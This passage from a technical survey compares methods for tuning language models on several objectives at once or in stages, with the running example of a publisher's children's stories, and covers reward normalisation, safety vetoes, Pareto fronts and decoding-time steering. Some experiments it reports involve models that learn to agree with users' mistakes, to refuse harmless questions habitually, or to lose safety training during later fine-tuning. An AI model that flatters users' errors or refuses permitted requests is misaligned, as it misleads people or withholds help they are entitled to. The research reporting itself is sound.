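| None; one | −0.71; 0.71 | −0.71; 0.71 |
| None; both | −0.71; 0.71 | −1.41; 1.41 |
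| One; both | −0.71; 0.71 | −0.71; 0.71 |
| Only the first; only the second | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

With equal weights, GDPO doesn't distinguish between three responses that each pass exactly one of two controls, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it would here too. Each response's two normalised scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they add up to zero.

Adding scores together also loses information when the scores are continuous. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write image captions that are accurate, complete and fluent. It proves that under GRPO, with the competing captions held fixed, a caption's advantage depends only on its total score. An accurate but clumsy caption therefore gets the same advantage as a fluent but mistaken one with the same total.

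Dividing each control's scores by their standard deviation within each group removes the problem of scale, since doubling all of one reward model's scores no longer affects the result. But the result is still a weighted sum, with weights that change from one group to the next, so a high score on one control can still make up for a low score on another.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on calling software tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the required format. Across five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and average correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the smaller model trained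 this way never produced the correct format.

In a test on competition mathematics, models were rewarded for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On the AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model originally answered 55.4% correctly and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. GRPO reduced the overruns to 2.1%, but accuracy fell to 50.2%. With GDPO, overruns dropped to 0.2% and accuracy fell less, to 53.1%. In programming, where a third reward was given for code that runs without errors, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO led to fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on all four test sets.

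A later comparison was less favourable to GDPO. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained models on the same tool-calling data and tested them on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO was ahead of GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but behind for the 3-billion-parameter model (35.6% against 36.3%). They attribute this to controls improving at different speeds. Once nearly every response does well on one control, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and separate normalisation enlarges them until they count as much as real differences on another control. They give more weight to controls whose scores still vary widely relative to their average, which raised GDPO's result for the larger model to 36.6%. The differences are all small, and the averages come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

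The weights are hard to use with either method. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed, because meeting the limit was much easier than solving the problems. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Granting the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Short wrong answers now received no reward, so the model could no longer make up for failing to solve a problem by meeting the length limit.

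### Violations that still pay off

GDPO can reward an unsafe response if it does well enough on other controls. Suppose the publisher's model writes four stories, and the first is the only one that is unsafe, the only one that raters like and the only one that is easy to read. Its normalised safety score is −1.5 and its other two scores are +1.5 each, so its advantage is +1.5. The three safe stories each get −0.5, so the training step makes the unsafe story more likely. Doubling the weight on safety would only give all four stories the same advantage.

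Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, object to such trade-offs in principle and exclude safety from the sum. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk with simulated dementia patients. A separate judge checks each conversation for violations, such as allowing something dangerous or coercing a patient whose distress is increasing. If there is a violation, a fixed negative value replaces the conversation's advantage on all the other controls.

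The researchers tested the models on 200 scenarios not used in training, with a language model from another developer as the judge.

| Training method | Conversations with a violation | Caregiving quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The veto accounts for most of the improvement in safety over GDPO but slightly lowers quality. The full method also adds feedback after every turn of the conversation and replaces standard deviations with ranks. Without the veto, those two changes gave the same quality but left violations at 6.8%.

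According to Song and colleagues, a conversation with a violation always gets a lower advantage than a clean one, but this is true only if the fixed penalty is large enough. The other controls contribute five ranked scores, each as low as −1, so a clean conversation could receive −5, and the penalty must be larger than 5 points. The veto makes violations less likely when the finished model is in use but does not block them, and it affects only the kinds of violation that the judge recognised during training.

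### Do fixed weights miss part of the Pareto front?

The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which improving one control would require worsening another. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common criticism that fixed weights find only the convex parts of this front and miss any points in a dent.

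The criticism is correct if the model must always give the same response. Suppose only three stories are possible. P scores 1 on the first control and 0 on the second, Q scores 0 and 1, and R scores 0.4 on both. No story is at least as good as another on both controls, so all three are on the Pareto front. But R never has the highest weighted sum, because if the weights add up to 1, R totals 0.4 and either P or Q totals at least 0.5.

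A language model, however, is a probability distribution over responses, and its average score on a control is the sum of each response's score times its probability. If a coin toss decides which of two models answers each prompt, the average scores of the combination lie exactly halfway between those of the two models. A biased coin gives any other point on the line between them. The set of achievable average scores is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so it has no dents. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every point on the front then maximises a weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights. In the example, writing P and Q equally often averages 0.5 on both controls, which is better than R.

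With equal weights, P, Q and all mixtures of the two have the same total, so the weights alone don't determine which one training will produce. The KL penalty removes these ties because, for each set of weights, the model given by the formula in the first section is the only solution to the penalised objective. The models within a given KL divergence of the reference model also form a convex set, so the argument still holds when the tuned model has to stay close to the reference model.

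Fixed weights can therefore miss part of the front only for another reason. A single network may be unable to reproduce the output distribution that results from choosing at random between two other networks. Averaging two networks' parameters isn't the same as mixing their output distributions, so the distributions that one network can represent need not form a convex set. Training may also stop before it reaches the maximum. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues show theoretically that trying enough different weights, and nearly maximising each weighted sum, finds every point that some weighted sum maximises. If every output distribution is allowed, these points make up the entire front. Training one model that takes the weights as input doesn't change which points the weights can reach.

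For the publisher, the more serious problem is that this front describes averages. The mixture of P and Q has better averages than R, but each story it produces scores 0 on one control. If the pass mark is 0.3 on both controls, R has a joint satisfaction rate of 100% and the mixture has a rate of 0%, yet no weighting of the raw scores gives R the highest total. A reward of 1 for passing both controls and 0 otherwise would rank R first. That reward is also a single number, so the problem is adding the scores, not scalarisation itself.

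Rewarding only joint success can provide too little training signal, because the model may rarely achieve it. If one story in ten passes every control, as in the first section's table, a group of four has a 66% chance of containing no passing story. All four stories then receive 0, so GRPO learns nothing from the group.

Li and colleagues instead rank the responses in a group by *dominance*. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every control and better on at least one. The responses that nothing dominates share the top rank, and a response that fails a control completely can be among them. P and R would both have the top rank, and with equal weights the method would still favour P, because it orders responses of the same rank by the weighted sum.

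### Combining gradients instead of scores

Other methods keep the controls' training signals separate for longer by giving each control its own loss. A loss's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters increases the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Adding weighted losses is equivalent to adding their gradients with the same weights. When the gradients conflict, the combined step can improve one control and worsen another, even if a different step would have improved both.

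*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate DPO loss for each control, so it needs no reward models. The method starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and looks for a correction that helps whichever control is improving least. A constant c limits the correction's length to a fraction of the original step's length.

Suppose the two gradients have a length of 1 and an angle of about 143° between them, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The uncorrected step reduces the first control's loss at a rate of 0.64 and increases the second's at a rate of 0.44. With c = 0.4, the corrected step reduces the first loss at a rate of 0.43 and increases the second at a rate of 0.18, less than half the uncorrected rate. Because the correction can put too much emphasis on a control that the user considers unimportant, Chen and colleagues also cap each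 control's coefficient in the correction at that control's weight.

The method's convergence theorem shows that wherever training settles, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero, so plain weighted training could have stopped at the same point. The correction may lead to a better stopping point or faster progress, but it does not reach any part of the Pareto front that weighted losses cannot.

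The correction does seem to help in practice. Chen and colleagues trained models to balance quality and conciseness using 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the less concise one. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only the corrected one also improved conciseness. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, when the weight on harmlessness was high, the corrected method scored slightly lower on harmlessness than the other methods and much higher on helpfulness. The researchers chose c separately for different models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8, a setting that plain weighted training doesn't have.

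Computing separate gradients also slows training. He et al. tested a different method, which uses gradients to adjust the weights during GRPO and GDPO training. With two controls, it made each training step take 159–189% longer. The method improved three of their four tool-calling results but lowered GRPO's accuracy on the larger model from 36.3% to 35.6%.

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that avoiding conflict at every step is too cautious, because a temporary loss on one control may lead to a better outcome for all of them. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, computes a separate advantage for each control at every token. If a token is bad for one control but the others gain overall, the method reduces that control's penalty, almost to zero if the gain is large enough. It makes this adjustment before the training step, so it doesn't need a separate gradient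 for each control.

The size of the reduction depends on how much the other controls gain, not on how much the losing control loses. Suppose a token has an advantage of +0.5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, with equal weights. A weighted sum discourages the token. At the settings that worked best for Tan and colleagues, their method ignores nearly all of the −2 and encourages the token. They prove that this leniency fades as training converges, but the proof assumes that the advantage estimates become less variable. They acknowledge that the leniency could last much longer in noisy training.

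On an 8-billion-parameter model, a language-model judge gave the researchers' method an average of 7.49 out of 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness. GAPO, a method that looks for steps that improve all the controls at once, averaged 7.03, but a model tuned for only one of the two controls reached 7.13. The standard deviations, which were above 2.5, measure how much scores varied across test answers, not how much they would vary across repeated training runs. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two rewards added up to 2.72, 1.66, 2.38 and 1.77 with the setting that controls leniency at 0.05, 0.5, 1 and 5, respectively. This irregular pattern suggests that chance may explain much of the differences.

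## Why does tuning for one control weaken the ones tuned before?

The methods in the previous section tune for every control at once. Developers often tune in stages instead, because the data for a new control tends to arrive after they have finished tuning for the old ones. Each stage can weaken the controls tuned before it. Some of this loss would happen even if training worked perfectly, and the formula for the tuned model shows how much.

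### When both stages work perfectly

Suppose a developer tunes a model for control A, takes the result as the new reference model, and tunes it for control B. Write a(y) and b(y) for a response's scores on the two controls, and β₁ and β₂ for the KL prices in the two stages. If each stage reaches its exact target, tuning for A multiplies the probability of every response by exp(a(y)/β₁), and tuning for B multiplies it again by exp(b(y)/β₂). The final model is

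model(y) proportional to original(y) × exp(a(y)/β₁ + b(y)/β₂)

Tuning once for a weighted sum of the two scores gives the same model, and so does tuning for B before A. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) use this to build SACPO, a method for finding the most helpful model whose average safety score stays above a threshold. They prove that a developer can reach this model by tuning for helpfulness and then for safety, provided the safety stage has the right strength. The proof relies on the KL penalty, because other measures of distance don't turn a sum of scores into a product of factors.

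This equivalence doesn't prevent control A from weakening. In the table from the first section, a story passes A if raters like it and B if it suits a ten-year-old. We first tune for A until 80% of stories pass A, which takes a factor of 4, and then for B until 80% pass B, which takes a factor of 8.5.

| | Both | A only | B only | Neither | A in total | B in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
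| After tuning for A | 16% | 64% | 16% | 4% | 80% | 32% |
| After then tuning for B | 40% | 19% | 40% | 1% | 59% | 80% |

Control A loses 21 percentage points in the second stage. Parameter damage can't explain the loss, because this calculation doesn't involve a network. After the first stage, raters like 50% of the suitable stories and 94% of the unsuitable ones. Tuning for B makes suitable stories more common without changing what they are like, so each percentage point that B gains lowers A by 0.44 points. Over the same stage, the joint satisfaction rate rises from 16% to 40%, so a developer who measured only control A would report forgetting in a model that had become much better for the publisher.

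The same reasoning works for scores of any kind. A slightly stronger second stage raises the probability of responses that score above average on B and lowers the rest, each in proportion to its distance from the average. If t = 1/β₂ is the strength of that stage, then

change in average a per unit of t = average of a × (b − average b) = covariance of a and b

where the averages run over the current model's responses. After the first stage in the table, the covariance is 0.16 − 0.80 × 0.32 = −0.096. The pass rate for B rises at a rate equal to its own variance, 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218, and dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate of −0.44. This rate stays fixed throughout because B is a pass/fail control. With graded scores the covariance shifts as tuning proceeds, so its value at the start predicts only the first small change.

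With many prompts, the formula computes the covariance among answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts. Tsoi and Dönmez predicted conflict from a score correlation that used only one answer per prompt, so it partly measured whether prompts that are easy for one control are also easy for the other. Predicting the loss would require several answers to each prompt.

A developer can compensate for this loss by tuning the earlier control past its target. If the first stage raises A to 92.5% and the second applies the same factor, about 12.3, to B, both controls end at 80% and the joint rate at 60%. But choosing these strengths in advance is as hard as choosing the weights for joint tuning. Methods that solve for all the controls together try to find those weights directly.

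Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B, a small conversational model, using a dataset of over 30,000 expert comparisons. Tuning for helpfulness made the model more helpful but less safe. Tuning for safety then restored much of the safety and reduced helpfulness only slightly, and with suitable settings the result beat a jointly trained model on both controls. When they tuned for safety first, the result was only about as good as the jointly trained model. In theory the order shouldn't matter, but the researchers conclude that this holds only partially. Their error bounds may explain why, since the bounds grow exponentially with the errors in the learned scores, and faster when β is small.

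GPT-4 judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts and safety on risky ones, so we can't tell from the small loss of helpfulness how the model behaves on requests where the two controls conflict.

### Losses that the trade-off can't explain

A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of response can change others that have nothing to do with the new control, an effect called *interference*. Interference and the trade-off both count as forgetting, but they need different remedies. A developer can reduce interference with a better training method, whereas the trade-off depends on which responses the model has to choose from.

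*Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four controls that can't conflict. Each control depended only on whether a response contained its own invented special token, so a response with all four tokens would satisfy every control. In the data for each control, the preferred response always contained that control's token, while each of the other tokens had a 10% chance of appearing in both responses. After four rounds of ordinary DPO, 99.7% of the model's responses contained the last token, but only 10.7%, 1.3% and 0% contained the three earlier ones. The later comparisons didn't penalize the earlier tokens, so a trade-off between controls can't explain their disappearance.

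Training that has nothing to do with safety can also weaken it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tuned several models for safety and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models' safety scores fell as they moved further from their starting point, though larger models lost less.

When the new control is pass/fail, we may be able to tell the two causes apart by checking what share of the suitable stories raters like. In the table, that share is exactly half both before and after the second stage, because reweighting changes only how common suitable stories are. If the share falls in a real model's answers to the same prompt after tuning for suitability, something besides the trade-off has weakened the earlier control.

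### Four pairs of controls in both orders

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of tuning for two preference controls in turn. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one control and then on another, using four datasets and both orders. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that here contained 84 million parameters, about 1% of the model's size.

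They tested the models on pairs of existing responses kept out of training, not on text the models generated. For each pair, they measured how much more strongly the tuned model favoured the preferred response than the original model had. This *margin* is a difference in log-probabilities multiplied by β, which was 0.3 throughout. Zero means no change from the original model.

On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness after helpfulness reduced the helpfulness margin by 69%, from 0.731 to 0.228. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by 24%, from 0.925 to 0.707. On HelpSteer2, the coherence margin fell by 22% after later verbosity training, and the verbosity margin fell by 7% after later coherence training. On PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, every margin rose during the second stage.

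If both stages reach their targets, the exact theory predicts that the log-probability changes add up. A control's final margin should then equal its margin after tuning for that control alone plus its margin after tuning for the other control alone. We can check this because the results cover both tuning orders and include scores for both controls after every stage.

| Control measured | Tuned for it alone | Tuned for the other alone | Sum | It first, then the other | The other first, then it |
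|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
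| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

Of the 16 final margins, 13 are within 15% of the predicted sum and the other three are within 27%. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 in a model already tuned for helpfulness and by 0.508 in one that wasn't. So the loss looks like a normal side effect of harmlessness training, with little sign that the earlier tuning was especially fragile. Order has some effect, most clearly for coherence, but tuning a control last doesn't always give it a higher margin. In two of the eight rows, both for harmlessness, the margin was higher when the control was tuned first.

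This agreement doesn't prove that the trade-off is the cause. Small changes to a network's parameters also have roughly additive effects, whatever produces them. And the theory assumes the side effect of harmlessness training but doesn't explain it. In HH-RLHF, less than 1% of the prompts appear in both halves of the data, and no pair has opposite labels in the two halves. The harmlessness data therefore contains almost no information about which answer to an ordinary request is better. The network must have extended what it learned from risky prompts to ordinary ones, and human raters might not agree that its less helpful answers to ordinary prompts are safer.

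Bhandari and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients. For each training step they measured in the second stage, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the step's direction and the direction that would have improved the earlier control. A cosine of −1 means the directions are opposite, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average for each of the eight runs was between −0.007 and 0.028. The researchers consider this suggestive evidence that the two controls do not directly oppose each other.

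It may be weaker than that. Two random directions in 84 million dimensions are also almost exactly perpendicular, so noise in gradients computed from small batches could hide that the average gradients really do oppose each other. Even slight opposition can add up over hundreds of steps. The comparison also uses five to eight measurements per run and leaves out how changes to the rest of the network would behave.

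The average margin can also hide losses on individual pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin roughly doubled during harmlessness training, from 0.622 to 1.230, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. Afterwards, the model favoured the more helpful response more strongly than the original model did on only 57.4% of pairs, down from 67.3% before harmlessness training. On HH-RLHF, the helpfulness losses were greatest among the pairs where the model had favoured the right answer most clearly. The study scored only fixed responses from one model with one random seed, so it didn't measure how often a tuned model's own answers satisfy either control or both.

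### Keeping the earlier control during later tuning

Lou and colleagues try to keep the earlier control by putting its score back into the later stage. Their method, Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO), maximises the new score subject to a limit on drift and a minimum average for each earlier score. As in DPO, a log-ratio between two models, here those after and before the first stage, stands in for the earlier control's reward model. With two controls, the target for the second stage is

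model₂(y) proportional to model₁(y) × exp((α × a(y) + b(y))/β)

where α sets how much the earlier control counts. Since model₁ already contains a factor of exp(a(y)/β), the final weight on the earlier score is 1 + α instead of 1. In theory, then, SPO does the same as overshooting in the first stage, except that the developer can choose the amount later. In practice, the loss makes smaller adjustments for pairs on which the two controls disagree and larger ones where they agree.

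In the four-token test, 50.3% of SPO's responses contained all four tokens, compared with 0% for ordinary sequential DPO. The individual tokens appeared in 98.0%, 77.7%, 64.7% and 83.3% of SPO's responses, so all four would appear together 41% of the time if they occurred independently.

The evidence from real controls is harder to interpret. The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, on data they had altered to include harmless but useless refusals. Raising α from 0 to 0.05 increased the final average helpfulness reward from 1.42 to 6.53, but raising α to 0.7 increased it only to 7.13. Harmlessness fell across the same three settings, from 2.29 to 1.30 and then to −1.42.

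A value of 0.05 increases the weight on helpfulness by only 5%, so the formula doesn't explain why most of the benefit appears at once. Ordinary sequential training may have made the model refuse habitually. After one pass through the harmlessness data, the model trained that way refused 62.5% of a set of safe questions, while the SPO model refused none. On the unaltered data, with harmlessness tuned first, SPO preserved harmlessness better than ordinary sequential DPO and did at least as well on helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers on about 76% of harmlessness prompts and 53–56% of helpfulness prompts.

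Another approach is to retune the earlier control before the later one has drifted far. In the publisher's table, raising A from 59% back to 80% lowers B only from 80% to 74%, and raising B back to 80% lowers A only to 79%. Each retuning lowers the other control by less than the one before, and the process converges on the model with both controls at 80%.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, apply a similar idea to imitating good answers and learning from preferences. Their algorithms, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, alternate between the two within a single run. They prove that training on one after the other gives a worse balance between the two objectives, and report that joint training does better with similar compute. This doesn't contradict the equivalence behind SACPO, which concerns two scores under a KL penalty,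 and it doesn't show how well alternation works for two preference controls.

Alternating requires the earlier training data. A KL penalty needs only the earlier prompts and a copy of the earlier model, and it discourages the new model from answering those prompts differently. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared this penalty with six other methods. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model's answers worse on other subjects too. They tried to confine the change to medicine using about 300 examples of good behaviour.

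Mixing these examples into the training data didn't protect the model's other answers. Giving the examples more weight did, but the model then learned less of the new behaviour. The KL penalty and a DPO loss on the same kind of data gave the best compromises, although neither removed the trade-off. The penalty probably worked better than the added examples because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while an example shows the network only one acceptable answer.

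The researchers also tried O-LoRA, which confines new training to directions perpendicular to those used for the earlier behaviour. It did so poorly that they left it out of their plots. This fits the sequential DPO study, where earlier controls weakened although the updates were nearly perpendicular. In a different experiment, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the best method removed from each training step the part that lay along the gradient for the earlier behaviour. The uncertainty across six runs was large, but the contrast is reasonable because a step perpendicular to old updates can still change the earlier behaviour.

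The choice of earlier prompts matters too. In that second experiment, training on maths problems made the model agree with users' mistakes. Examples of correcting users about capital cities didn't prevent this on the maths problems used in training, but examples of correcting users on those same problems did. A publisher who wanted to preserve safety while tuning for reading level would probably need prompts about risky games, medicines and strangers, instead of one convenient set of safety questions.

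### Preparing for tuning that hasn't happened yet

A developer who releases a model can't control how other people fine-tune it. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore change the first stage. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), aims to maximize the lowest average reward among all models within a given average KL divergence of the one in training.

This could work because the covariance in the formula can't be larger in size than the product of the two scores' standard deviations. If all the stories a model writes for a prompt are about equally suitable, tuning for popularity can't make them much less suitable by favoring some over others. If the model instead reaches the same average by mixing very suitable stories with very unsuitable ones, tuning could lower suitability much more.

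For each prompt, FRPO replaces the average reward with

−λ log(average of exp(−r(x, y)/λ))

Low-scoring responses dominate this expression when λ is small. At λ = 0.2, the value is 0.5 for a model whose responses all score 0.5, but 0.14 for a model whose responses score 0 and 1 equally often. For large λ, the expression is close to the average reward minus the variance divided by 2λ, and as λ approaches infinity the method becomes GRPO.

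The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for safety with FRPO and with GRPO, then fine-tuned both versions on GSM8K maths problems. The FRPO version refused more of the harmful requests afterwards. It had learned the maths just as well, with 56.2% correct against 55.5% for GRPO, so its advantage didn't come from learning less. FRPO kept the higher safety score in 48 fine-tuning settings with different datasets, learning rates and amounts of training.

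They also trained a maths model to about 73% accuracy with each method and then fine-tuned it to write code. Maths accuracy fell to 42.3% for the GRPO version and 64.5% for the FRPO version with λ = 2, while both reached about 62% on programming. FRPO's result depended a good deal on λ, as maths accuracy was only 44.5% with λ = 10 and 53.6% with λ = 0.5. The theory suggests setting λ in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward, and the best values in the safety and maths experiments, 0.2 and 2, roughly followed this rule.

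When the later stage was itself preference tuning for helpfulness, smaller values of λ preserved more safety and larger values gave slightly more helpfulness. FRPO therefore favours the earlier control but does not remove the conflict between the two. Favouring the earlier control may be a disadvantage if a change in compliance policy requires that control to change.

### Four stages in a row

Two stages don't show whether losses accumulate. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in four stages: mathematics, searching for information, handling customers of an online shop, and following detailed instructions. Each of these capabilities has its own prompts, whereas the publisher's controls all apply to the same story. The study then compared four ways of recovering what the model had lost. Each column below gives the score on one test for one capability.

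| Model | Maths | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After maths training | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search training | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After shop training | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instruction training | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Final model, then learning from earlier versions | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
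| Final model, then imitating specialists | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the four versions' parameters | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Separate adapters for each capability | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Losses didn't build up steadily. Search training barely affected maths, but shop training wiped out nearly all the gains in both maths and search. Instruction training then more than doubled the search score without further search practice. Some of this rebound came from instruction training itself, which alone raised the original model's search score from 13.3 to 26.4. The final score of 33.5 is higher, which suggests that part of the earlier skill had survived. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar findings, in which a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to a task. A low score straight after a new stage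 is therefore a poor guide to how much retraining the old control will need.

The training method may also matter. Hou and colleagues report that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs than when they imitate fixed examples. In *ACLArena*, imitation typically changed the parameters three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. But the search and shop stages both began with imitation, and only the shop stage caused a collapse, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

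Learning from earlier versions gave the best balance of the methods that end with one shared set of parameters. The final model answers prompts from all four stages and is trained to match the token probabilities of the version saved after each prompt's stage. This is close to the KL penalty on earlier prompts, except that each stage has its own reference model. The method recovered most of the lost maths ability and all of the lost search ability, but lowered the shop test score by about two points.

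Averaging the parameters did much worse on the shop test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that merging failed to reduce forgetting, even with only two models. Averaging worked better in the SACPO experiments, which combined a helpful model with an overcautious one, so its success seems to depend heavily on which models a developer chooses.

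The separate adapters did best overall, because a router chooses which ones to use and the capabilities no longer have to share all their parameters. Wang and colleagues could use a router because a maths problem and a customer's complaint arrive as different prompts. A child's request for a wolf story needs all four of the publisher's controls in the same answer, so the publisher can't send it to an adapter for just one of them.

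## Why does steering during generation miss the correlations between controls?

Tuning changes the model's parameters, so adding a control requires more training and may weaken the controls tuned before. Controlled generation doesn't change them, so a developer can add a control by adding another scorer. But separately trained scorers don't capture which controls tend to succeed in the same story. Even if each scorer is accurate, together they can steer the model towards stories that don't satisfy all the controls.

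### Steering with gradients

As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for the tokens so far and uses them to predict the next one. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by changing these stored results. Before each new token, their method, PPLM, uses a small classifier to read the model's internal state and estimate the probability that the text has an attribute such as positive sentiment. PPLM then shifts the stored results slightly in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and usually repeats this three to ten times. Finally, the model recomputes its next-token probabilities and draws a token.

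PPLM's sentiment classifier needs only about 1,000 parameters of its own, and a list of words is enough to control the topic. Like RLHF, PPLM penalises KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions to guard against nonsense that happens to score well. It also blends the modified and unmodified probabilities before sampling each token.

PPLM lets a developer run several classifiers at once, each with its own strength, for example to get a text that is both positive and about politics. But it improves each attribute in the text up to and including the next token, and this partial text may be a poor guide to the finished text.

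### Predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained their classifiers to look ahead. They took finished texts, labelled each by whether it had the attribute, cut it off at every possible point, and gave each fragment the label of the finished text. A classifier trained on these fragments estimates the probability that an unfinished text will end up with the attribute. By Bayes' rule,

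P(next token, given the text so far and the attribute) is proportional to P(next token, given the text so far) × P(attribute, given the text so far and the next token)

The main model supplies the first factor on the right, and the classifier supplies the second. To save time, FUDGE runs the classifier on only the 200 tokens to which the main model assigns the highest probability.

The researchers tested this by having the model complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the line before it and end a sentence. They trained a separate predictor for each requirement and added the three log-probabilities to the main model's. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear" after exactly ten syllables. The model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but the rhyme would have come too early, so it wrote "pretty" first.

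FUDGE met all three requirements at once for 44% of the 154 opening lines, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and 0% for both PPLM and unsteered GPT-2. That is a good rate, since the same checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. Adding the log-probabilities assumes that the three requirements are independent across the possible endings of an unfinished line. Yang and Klein expected this to be roughly true of metre, rhyme and sentence endings.

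*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) calls such a predictor a prefix scorer. The scorer can adjust every token, as FUDGE does, or the main model can write several versions of the next block of text and keep the one with the highest score.

### Combining whole models

Another approach uses complete language models as the scorers. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) add and subtract the models' next-token log-probabilities. The models can be the same network with different prompts. For a one-sentence fairy tale, they started with a model prompted to write for children, but the result didn't sound childlike. They then subtracted 0.6 times the log-probabilities of the same model prompted to write for adults, and the new sentence featured a rainbow unicorn and a land made of candy. Next, they added a classifier for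 formality.

A sum can't easily introduce words that have a very low probability under one of the models. A "union" operation addresses this by taking the larger of the two models' probabilities for each token. That helps an unusual attribute to appear, but it favours tokens that are likely under either model, whereas the publisher needs stories that satisfy every control.

Dekoninck and colleagues prove that their weighted sum gives the best compromise between the models, measured by the weighted total of the KL divergences from the new next-token distribution to each of the originals. The theorem covers one token at a time, so it doesn't establish that a series of good compromises produces a good finished text.

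Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, combines models that developers have already tuned for one control each. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) presents it as a way to serve several controls with no further training. The idea follows from the formula for a tuned model. If two models each reach their exact target, with the same reference model and the same β, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, then

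model₁(y)^w₁ × model₂(y)^w₂ is proportional to reference(y) × exp([w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y)]/β)

The right-hand side is what tuning for the weighted sum would have produced. The equation holds for whole responses, but MOD has to multiply the models' probabilities one token at a time. The paper acknowledges that this may make the results worse.

### Why predictions don't add up as scores do

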